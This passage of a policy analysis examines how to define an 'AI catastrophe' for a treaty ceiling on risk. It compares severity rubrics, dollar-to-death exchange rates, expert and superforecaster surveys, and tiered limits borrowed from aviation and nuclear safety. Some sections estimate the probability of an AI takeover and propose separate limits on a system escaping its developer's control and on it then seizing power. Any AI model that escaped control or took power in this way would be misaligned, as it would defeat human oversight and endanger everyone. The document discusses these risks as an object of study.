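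Other organizations count slow harm. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) lists climate change and ecological collapse alongside weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and military decisions made with AI. The only climate changes among the American act's examples are "sudden and severe" ones, but RAND interpreted the act's general definition to include slower harm. In one of RAND's examples, companies and governments build AI into critical infrastructure, and small harms might accumulate over a long period until civilization collapses. The five-year rule would not cover this unless the final collapse was both fast and extremely deadly.

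To reduce the world's population by 10% in five years, a threshold used in some forecasting questions, a catastrophe would have to kill more than 10% of people. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die, which adds 350 million people in five years. If those figures stayed the same apart from the catastrophe, it would have to kill almost 1.2 billion people to reduce the population by 10%, or 820 million.

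Drafters who want to include slow disasters could count excess deaths, meaning deaths above the expected number, over twenty years. This works better with a high threshold than with a low one. At today's rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in that time anyway, so a 5% error in estimating that total would amount to 60 million deaths. An error of that size could decide whether a disaster passed a threshold of 10 million, but it would rarely matter for a threshold of 820 million.

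### Deaths, money and political harm on one scale

A definition limited to deaths would miss an economic collapse or a worldwide dictatorship. The Delphi rubric, which MIT FutureTech published in full, is meant to cover both by describing five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
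| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

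The other seven are damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, harmful content, discrimination, and violations of human rights and privacy. If an outcome involved several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached:

severity = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

Each *s* is the level for one kind of harm. Under this rule, harms at a lower level never add up to a higher level. A war that killed 900,000 people, cost $9 billion and ended in an authoritarian takeover would be Severe for all three kinds of harm, and so Severe overall. Online fraud that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be Catastrophic.

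To judge whether $100 billion is really as bad as a million deaths, drafters need an exchange rate. Economists often use the value of a statistical life, which they can infer from what people pay for safety. Suppose that 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 10,000. Together they have paid $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. At that value:

$100 billion ÷ $10 million per life = 10,000 lives

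The financial threshold is therefore equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the rubric's one million. To match the rubric, it would have to be $10 trillion.

The rubric's exchange rate between money and casualties also varies by level. The lower thresholds of the Substantial and Severe levels work out to $1 million per casualty, the same rate that Bostrom and Cirkovic implied at both of their reference points. At the lower threshold of the Catastrophic level, the rate falls to $100,000 per death. It would have been $10,000 if the survey team had kept its first financial threshold of $10 billion.

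The team raised that threshold after a pilot test because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large to be Severe and too small to be Catastrophic. The new threshold may also still be too low, because the survey asked about harm over five years without saying whether to add separate losses together. An expert who added them would rate a risk that cost $20 billion a year as Catastrophic, although some risks had already passed half that amount.

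An alternative is to add the harms together on a common scale:

H = D + M ÷ v

*D* is the number of deaths, *M* is the financial loss and *v* is the value of a statistical life. With *v* at $10 million, the hypothetical epidemic scores 700,000, of which 600,000 comes from deaths and 100,000 from financial loss. If the threshold were a million, the epidemic would no longer count as a catastrophe, even though its financial loss is ten times the rubric's financial threshold. A war that killed 950,000 people and cost $1 trillion would count, with a score of 1,050,000.

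This method makes drafters state an exchange rate between deaths and money, which could be awkward in a treaty. People in poor countries can pay less for safety, so estimates of *v* based on payments are lower there. If each country used its own value, the treaty would equate a death in a poor country with a smaller financial loss. With one value for everyone, rich countries would still reach the threshold more easily through financial losses. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person alive but more than the yearly output of many small economies. Some of those economies could be ruined without their losses reaching the threshold.

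Political harm has no comparable dollar value. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggests that authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might belong beside more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. If that is right, and $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, lock-in is at least 10,000 times as bad as a $100 billion loss, though both qualify as Catastrophic. Some of the political descriptions are also imprecise. For example, a "total surveillance state" is Catastrophic, but the rubric doesn't specify whether one country would be enough.

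The survey team needed a common scale to compare 24 very different risks, and it proposed a separate study to find thresholds that experts could agree on. A rough scale can still show which risks worry experts most, but it is less suitable for a legal ceiling, because where the financial threshold is set could determine whether the world is over the limit.

Another solution is to treat each kind of harm separately. A RAND research brief lists deaths, unstable ecosystems, unstable societies and reduced human capability as separate consequences. Governments could set a limit for each one without deciding how many deaths would be as bad as a dictatorship. They would still have to decide how strict to make each limit, which would show how much they cared about each kind of harm.

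### The case for a broad definition

A broad definition covers disasters that governments already fear. Governments have experienced pandemics, wars and financial crises, and many have agencies that prepare for them. A finance minister who doubts that AI could exterminate humanity may still worry about an attack that closes the world's banks for a month. Countries that build no advanced AI also have a reason to sign, because they could suffer from a disaster that begins elsewhere. The Global Challenges Foundation similarly argues that states without nuclear weapons should have a voice in talks on reducing nuclear risk.

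As with extinction, governments could agree to such a limit without settling how much future generations matter. They also wouldn't have to predict whether the survivors could recover, which would be hard because, as RAND notes, researchers poorly understand how societies recover from collapse. A collapse might also lead to extinction later, because the survivors could no longer protect themselves from other dangers or because they still had nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. A limit on large recoverable disasters would therefore reduce some of the risk of permanent ones.

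A limit that covers more kinds of catastrophe also makes it harder to move risk from one category to another. Bostrom and Cirkovic warn that a precaution against one danger can create new ones and increase the total risk. For example, a government might prevent terrorists from misusing AI by putting every powerful system under the control of one security agency. Under a limit that covered only misuse, this would count as an improvement, even if the agency could now seize power. A broader limit would include both dangers, provided its definition of catastrophe covered political harm.

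### The case against

The main drawback of a broad limit is that it covers losses of very different kinds. Suppose a treaty allows a 5% chance per decade of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a million people. That 5% could be made up of a 4.9% chance of a disaster from which humanity recovers and a 0.1% chance of extinction, or of a 2% chance of a recoverable disaster and a 3% chance of extinction. A government could move from the first combination to the second without breaking the treaty, even though extinction would become thirty times as likely.

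Supporters could answer that the same precautions often prevent both kinds of disaster, as secure laboratories make both small and large epidemics less likely. But some precautions help with only one. Better backups would let banks recover from a cyberattack but would not stop an AI system from seizing power. If backups were cheaper than research on controlling AI, a limit covering both kinds of disaster would encourage governments to buy backups first and then use the reduction in risk to allow more dangerous development.

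The other objection is that almost any large crisis will soon involve AI, because banks, armies and hospitals will all use it. Suppose that crises costing more than $100 billion occur every five years on average, regardless of AI. If the causal test requires only that AI played some part, the chance of at least one "AI catastrophe" in a decade will approach 86%. No government could keep that chance below 5% by making AI safer.

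A stricter causal test would help, but it is hard to apply to events this large. If generals start a war on the advice of an AI system, historians may argue for decades about whether they would have started it anyway. A budget for the risk that AI adds would avoid judging each war separately, but it requires a baseline estimate of the risk without AI, which becomes more speculative as AI spreads through society. The problem is less serious for the tournament's definition, because the background rate of disasters that kill a tenth of humanity is close to zero.

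### How global catastrophe fares on the tests

A limit on global catastrophe would cover more of what people fear than a limit on extinction would, including engineered pandemics and wars that leave survivors. How much more depends on the definition. The tournament's definition would exclude a takeover in which nobody died and a war that killed 300 million people. The Delphi rubric covers both, but it also covers fraud.

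Bostrom and Cirkovic's partial list of past global catastrophes includes at least five from the twentieth century: the two world wars, the 1918 influenza, Stalin's rule and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. That is at least one every twenty years on average, a useful starting point for estimating the background risk but not the risk that AI adds. Even when a catastrophe is precisely defined, forecasters may disagree about its probability. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts disagreed most sharply about the catastrophic level.

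People would easily recognize a disaster far above the threshold, but not one close to it. Countries reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, while the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Whether the pandemic passed a threshold of 10 million depends on the method of counting. A treaty would have to specify how deaths are counted and who counts them. "Civilization-scale" political harm would be even harder to verify, and governments could argue about almost any case under wording like that of the American act.

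The cause would also be difficult to trace, because a global catastrophe usually grows through a chain of failures. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that in many kinds of disaster, much of the damage comes from the breakdown of social order. If an AI-assisted cyberattack cut off electricity and most of the victims died in the riots and food shortages that followed, the company that built the AI would share responsibility with the attackers, the power companies and the governments that failed to distribute food.

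States with different values could readily accept a limit based on deaths, as long as the threshold was not too high. Only India and China have more than 820 million people, so the loss of any other country's entire population would not count as a global catastrophe under the tournament's definition. Few governments would sign a treaty that used this definition. A threshold of one million or 10 million deaths would be easier to accept. Adding authoritarian lock-in would probably lose the support of authoritarian governments, as a limit on disempowerment would.

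## How the definition changes the estimated probability

The estimated probability of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on how much harm an event must cause to count as one. In the ninth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity by 2050, the same panel's median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

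### One panel, two events

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. Most of its superforecasters earned that label by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

| AI event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
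|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | – | 62% | – |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Median forecasts of LEAP experts.*

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The 62% forecast doesn't assume either scenario, which makes the comparison a little untidy. A forecaster's overall estimate is an average of the estimates for each scenario, weighted by how likely the scenarios are:

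P(E) = P(slow) × P(E given slow) + … + P(rapid) × P(E given rapid)

If progress between the two extremes carries a risk between the two estimates, the larger catastrophe has an overall probability of 1% to 5%, and the smaller event is 12 to 62 times as likely.

The 23% for the rapid scenario in LEAP's first report came from asking experts to predict what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. That share is not the scenario's probability, so it can't be used as the missing weight. The organizers corrected the report after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

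An AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also kills more than 50 people. Someone who accepted both median estimates and expected rapid progress would therefore assign 57 of the 62 percentage points to events that kill more than 50 people but less than a tenth of humanity. Panelists most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

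The rule for adding losses together could matter as much as the threshold. Even with slow AI progress, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. If those forecasts are right and losses do not fall in any year, they will total at least $120 billion from 2026 through 2029. A treaty that added up several years of cybercrime could therefore make a "$100 billion catastrophe" almost certain, unless the treaty's causal test excluded crimes in which AI played little part.

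Including political harm would raise the estimate too. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. That forecast covers democratic decline from any cause, not just AI, but it suggests that a definition with a political threshold could produce a far higher probability than one that counts only mass death.

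In LEAP, the median expert gave a 15% chance that, under rapid AI progress, a catastrophe from any cause would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that one caused by AI would. Some panelists thought AI would become so involved in every kind of disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated the other main dangers as separate from AI.

At lower thresholds, the background risk is larger. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, put the chance of a natural pandemic that kills more than a million people in a year at 22% over the next decade. Four such pandemics in the past century would suggest an even higher figure:

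1 − (1 − 4/100)¹⁰ ≈ 33.5%

Either figure alone would break a 1% ceiling on total risk.

### Different panels and different thresholds

In the 2026 Delphi study, experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. These capabilities include skill at deception, weapons development and cyberattacks, and the estimate covers both misuse by people and harm the AI causes by itself. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert estimated a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.01%. The Delphi figure is about 60 times the median for the tournament's AI experts and more than 2,000 times the median for its superforecasters.

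*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes the gap to its lower threshold of one million deaths, instead of about 800 million. Its rubric also counts financial and political harm. These differences must explain some of the gap, but they can't explain why the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of 35, since both were estimating the same event.

The studies also summarized their answers differently. Each Delphi expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, and the researchers reported the mean share for the highest level. The tournament's figures are medians, which are much less sensitive to a few very high answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, answers to one question about extinction or disempowerment had a mean of 16.2% but a median of 5%.

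The Delphi estimate also assumes that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. If they take practical and cost-effective ones, the estimate falls to 12%. The specialists who made it rated only the risks they knew about, and some had volunteered for the study. The researchers acknowledge that this may have selected unusually worried people.

Comparing the Delphi figure with LEAP's instead of the tournament's removes one of these differences, the three years between the studies. LEAP used the same threshold as the tournament, a tenth of humanity, and its median expert put the probability by 2030 at no more than 1%, even if AI progresses rapidly. The Delphi figure is still more than 20 times as high.

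LEAP's experts gave its smaller event a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies a probability of about 62% × 25%, or 15.5%, by that year. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure, 21.5%, for one type of risk alone and over a slightly shorter period. LEAP's figure should be the higher one, because any single AI event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also meet its threshold. Political harm and accumulated losses count only in the Delphi study, so they could account for some of the difference. The rest probably comes from the choice of experts and how the researchers collected and averaged their answers.

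Online forecasts don't always give stricter definitions lower probabilities. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), a page on a forecasting website, also lists a 40% chance that an AI malfunction will kill at least 1,000 people or do $200 billion of damage before 2032. That definition is stricter than LEAP's in every respect, but the probability is more than twice as high. Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, gave a 32% chance of a disaster before 2030 with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests that this figure was higher than those for similar questions because financial damage alone could qualify and because misuse and the use of AI in conflict counted.

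Even for roughly the same event, estimates vary so much with who answers that a government could get almost any figure it wanted by choosing the panel. The median probability of human extinction or a permanent loss of power was 5% among AI researchers in 2023 and 25% among attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 70% among 89 people who had just attended an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard question assumed that nobody would impede AI development, which probably raised the answers.

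### Catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

The tournament's estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but they can be used to compare two definitions across three periods. Hadshar and the organizers reported that the estimates came from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| AI event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
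| The same | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| The same | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For the period to 2100, experts gave catastrophe four times the probability they gave extinction, and superforecasters gave it almost six times. The experts' estimates were also higher than the superforecasters', by a factor of about six for catastrophe and eight for extinction. A treaty's choice of forecasters could therefore matter as much as its choice between these two definitions.

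The definition made a bigger difference over shorter periods. The superforecasters thought catastrophe by 2030 was 100 times as likely as extinction by then. They may have thought eight years was too short for AI to become capable of killing almost everyone, but long enough for it to help cause a very deadly disaster.

The definition also changed which danger the superforecasters considered more likely. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI a 2.13% chance. For extinction, they gave AI 0.38% and nuclear weapons 0.074%. Officials who relied on these forecasts would give priority to nuclear weapons if they wanted to prevent catastrophes, and to AI if they cared only about extinction.

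The estimates also depended on how capable participants expected AI to become. After the tournament, the organizers asked some of them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Here the term means cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or transform the world as much. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Unlike the original question, the later one did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

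Both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason to distrust the low figures in the table, but it does not show that the high ones were right, since a person can underestimate the pace of progress and still overestimate the harm that follows.

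### Four answers from one person

In September 2026, a researcher's resignation post about AI risk drew more than 110 million views, and many people first learned that researchers give probabilities such as 10% or 20% for AI catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the alarm that followed. Such a number could refer to any of several outcomes, even when one person makes all the estimates.

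In 2023, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on aligning AI with human intentions, gave different probabilities for different definitions of catastrophe. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the development of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, including an 11% chance that they would die because of a takeover. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years.

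These figures fit together if they are split into four outcomes that don't overlap.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% |
| Most humans die without an AI takeover | 9% |
| Humanity damages its future in some other way | 15% |

The 22% for takeover is the sum of an 11% chance of takeover with mass death and an 11% chance of takeover without it. The 20% for mass death is the same 11% chance of both plus a 9% chance of mass death without takeover. The fourth outcome, irreversible damage to the future without takeover or mass death, adds 15% and brings the total to 46%. These sums assume that any takeover would happen within the ten years, which Christiano thought almost certain, and that every takeover or loss of most of humanity would damage the future irreversibly.

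The same set of estimates from Christiano would give a starting probability of 11% for a limit on AI-caused mass death, 22% for a limit on takeover and 46% for a limit on existential catastrophe. None of these is a probability of extinction, because the mass death estimate is for the death of "most humans", by which he meant more than half.

Christiano's figures would be difficult to use in a treaty. His ten-year period begins when powerful AI is built, so officials would need a separate forecast of that date to work out the risk by 2050. He also warned that his answers varied from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. How the estimates compare with each other is more informative than the exact percentages.

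### A disagreement that almost disappeared

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 skeptics to study how they would respond to a different question. All of the worried participants were experts in relevant fields, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read background material, discussed their forecasts and looked for developments that might change their minds.

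At the end of the study, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.12%. The participants could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers then asked about a wider range of harm over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major decline in population and very low self-reported well-being. The median estimate was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the skeptics. The worried group's estimate was a third higher than the skeptics', compared with about 170 times as high on the previous question.

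Both the event and the period had changed. The original event was very narrow, requiring extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover would not count if the economy grew and two million people survived. The organizers had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but struggled to find workable criteria for a lasting dystopia or the destruction of humanity's potential.

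A rough calculation suggests that both changes mattered to the skeptics. At a constant yearly risk, a 30% chance over a thousand years corresponds to about 2.7% by 2100:

1 − 0.7^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%

If the skeptics thought the risk was constant over the thousand years, broadening the event would have raised their estimate from 0.12% to 2.7%, and lengthening the period would have raised it to 30%. They spread the risk more evenly over that period than the worried group did, but they may not have thought it was constant.

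The two groups still disagreed about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected this by 2450. A limit on the risk up to 2050 would bring back most of their disagreement. Extending the limit to a thousand years would make their estimates similar, but no government could plausibly promise to keep it for that long.

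### When the narrower event seems more likely

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a result that seems illogical from its survey question about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The survey used three wordings of the question and assigned them at random, so no researcher saw more than one.

| Cause and period | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
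| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

A failure to control advanced AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause such an outcome. The estimate for the question about control should therefore have been no higher than the estimate for the broader question, but its median was twice as high.

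The 2022 survey had found the same two medians with far fewer respondents. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that the difference between them might arise because different people had answered the two questions. People also tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, which can make a small difference look large. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51%, depending on the wording, and a shift of that size can double the median from 5% to 10%.

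Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 2023 result, because the means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error calculated from the published sample sizes and spreads. A difference this large would be unusual if the wording had no effect. Perhaps the mention of lost control made respondents think of a specific danger that they overlooked when they read about "AI advances" in general.

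The form of the answer can matter far more. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". *Thousands of AI Authors* suggests that technical training might make researchers less susceptible to this effect, but doesn't rule out that it influenced their answers.

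A treaty body cannot safely compare forecasts for two definitions if different people estimated each one, because the narrower event may receive a higher estimate without being more likely. The body should ask the same people about both, point out when one event includes the other, and let them correct any contradiction. Even then, all their estimates might be too high or too low.

### Are the numbers too unreliable?

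The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they compare these forecasts with two more reliable kinds. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining a physical model with thousands of observed smaller impacts. Forecasters estimating the risk of extinction from AI have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory, so they rely on judgement.

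A good record on other questions would not show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, it would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. If a panel put the risk of extinction at 1%, its record could not show whether the true risk was thousands of times lower.

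Because results will take so long to arrive, the tournament rewarded people who accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this does not help if everyone lacks evidence or shares the same bias. The questions resolved so far do not show which group to trust more, either. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

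AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends asking researchers for their guesses. Governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, and many informed people may guess better than a few officials. The FAQ also responds to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human AI gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This is good evidence that the figure reflects a common view among researchers, though that view could still be wrong.

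If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody should treat 5% or 0.38% as a measurement, but the logical relations between the definitions would still hold. Over the same period, an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity cannot be more likely than an AI event that kills at least 50 people, and human extinction caused by AI cannot be more likely than either.

The size of the gap is less certain. If forecasters exaggerated every probability tenfold, the ratio between the probabilities under two definitions would stay the same. But if they were reluctant to give figures below 1%, they would exaggerate the risk of the rarer event more, and the true gap would be larger than the one in their answers. The objection is also weaker for smaller events, because people can count them.

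### One ceiling, many verdicts

Suppose governments agreed to keep the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at or below 1%, but put off defining "catastrophe". Based on these estimates, the definition they later chose might determine whether the risk was already above the limit.

| Event | Period | Panel | Estimate | 1% ceiling by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 62% | Exceeded 62 times over |
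| A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | By 2030 | Delphi experts, 2025 | 21.5% | Exceeded at least 21 times over |
| More than 10% of humanity, rapid progress | By 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 5% | Exceeded five times over |
| More than 10% of humanity, slow progress | By 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 1% | Just met |
| More than 10% of humanity | By 2050 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.73% | Met |
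| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | By 2050 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 1.1% | Slightly exceeded |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | By 2050 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.03% | Met easily |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | Skeptics, 2023 | 0.12% | Met |
| AI takeover | No fixed date | Christiano, 2023 | 22% | Cannot be judged |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | No fixed date | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Cannot be judged |

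An estimate for another year can sometimes show whether the probability by 2050 is over the ceiling. That probability must be at least as high as the probability by 2030, so the Delphi figure for 2030 implies that the world is over the ceiling. It also can't be higher than the probability by 2100, so the skeptics' figure for 2100 implies that the world is under it.

If AI progress is slow, a government that trusted LEAP's experts could meet a 1% ceiling on the probability of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 without doing anything new. If the same ceiling covered events with 50 deaths, the government would have to reduce the risk by more than 98%. At a steady rate, a 1% probability by 2050 means about one such event every 2,400 years worldwide. Almost any widespread use of AI in hospitals, vehicles or power stations might break that limit.

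Governments could instead aim to halve each risk. Under rapid progress, the ceilings would then be 31% for the smaller event and 2.5% for the larger one. But a minister might struggle to justify a safety treaty that allowed a 31% chance of something it called a catastrophe.

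## How to weigh catastrophes of different severity

Under a single ceiling on AI events that kill at least a million people, an epidemic that kills two million and the extinction of humanity count equally. Governments that consider extinction worse need a way to give it more weight, and the weight they choose determines how many smaller disasters they would accept to avoid a larger one.

### Four designs

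The simplest design is a single threshold, which limits the probability of any event at or above a severity *s*:

P(severity ≥ s) ≤ b

It assumes that all events above the threshold are equally bad and that events below it don't matter.

A budget of expected harm multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity and adds up the results:

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … ≤ H

Under this design, governments may trade any harm for any other at a fixed rate. If severity is measured in deaths, a 1 in 8,200 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people counts as much as the certain death of one million.

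Governments could also set a separate limit for each band of severity. Per decade, they might allow a 5% chance of a disaster that kills at least a million people but leaves survivors, and a 0.01% chance of extinction. A country that stayed below one limit could not use the difference to exceed the other. Within the first band, however, a disaster that kills a million people would count as much as one that kills a billion.

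Finally, governments could give the worst tier absolute priority. They would compare policies by the probability of extinction and consider lesser disasters only to break a tie. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify any increase in the risk of lesser disasters.

The four designs can favour different policies. Suppose a government must choose between the following three, with invented probabilities for the next decade.

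| Policy | Disaster that kills a million | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models, open to everyone | 30% | 0.0009% | 374,000 |
| Stronger models, strict rules on access | 4% | 0.001% | 122,000 |
| Extremely capable models, run by one agency | 1% | 0.1% | 8.2 million |

With a single threshold of a million deaths, the agency looks safest, because the total chance of an event above the threshold is only 1.1%. But it carries 100 times the extinction risk of the strict access rules. A budget of expected harm favours the access rules. So do separate ceilings of 5% on the risk of a million deaths and 0.01% on the risk of extinction, since each of the other policies breaks one of them. If preventing extinction had absolute priority, the government would have to choose the weak open models. Compared with the access rules, this would make extinction less likely by one in a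 million but add 26 percentage points to the risk of a million deaths.

None of these designs accounts for who suffers the harm. Koessler and colleagues observe that risk thresholds are based mainly on the principle of utility, which concerns total harm and benefit, but that regulators can include other principles. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits on the risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

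### Tiers in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators use a separate limit for each level of severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by their effects and gives an approximate limit for each class.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
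| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

The limit becomes 100 times stricter with each step. There is no higher tier for larger airplanes, so a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill 300.

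Aviation safety limits apply to each way an airplane can fail, not to the airplane as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the total. A global limit on AI risk would similarly need to be divided among developers.

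In addition to using these numbers, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it warns that a calculation is usually not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable. For some evacuation equipment, it could not determine the probabilities because emergencies vary so much, so it asks for particular design features or reliability tests. AI risks are hard to estimate for a similar reason, and a treaty could require specific safeguards in any tier where nobody can estimate the risk.

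Nuclear regulators set separate limits for different stages of an accident. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million. If the risk of core damage is at its limit, no more than one such accident in 100 may lead to a large release. France's limit on reactor failure is ten times as strict as the American one.

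An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by setting one limit on the risk that a system escapes its developer's control and a much lower limit on the risk that it escapes and then takes power. Escapes would probably be more common than takeovers, so people could learn about the risk of escape from experience. They would still need to know how often an escape leads to a takeover to estimate the risk of takeover.

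### Limits that fall as deaths rise

Tiers create sudden jumps. An event that kills 999,999 people may fall into a lower tier than one that kills a million, although it is hardly less terrible. An F–N line avoids this by setting a limit for every number of deaths. *F* is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the general form:

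F(N) ≤ C ÷ N<sup>a</sup>

*C* is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with at least one death, and *a* sets how steeply the limit falls as deaths increase. If *a* is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, and engineers call the line risk-neutral. If *a* is 2, it must be 100 times as rare, and the line is risk-averse. Real disasters may follow a similar formula, but an F–N line describes only what regulators permit.

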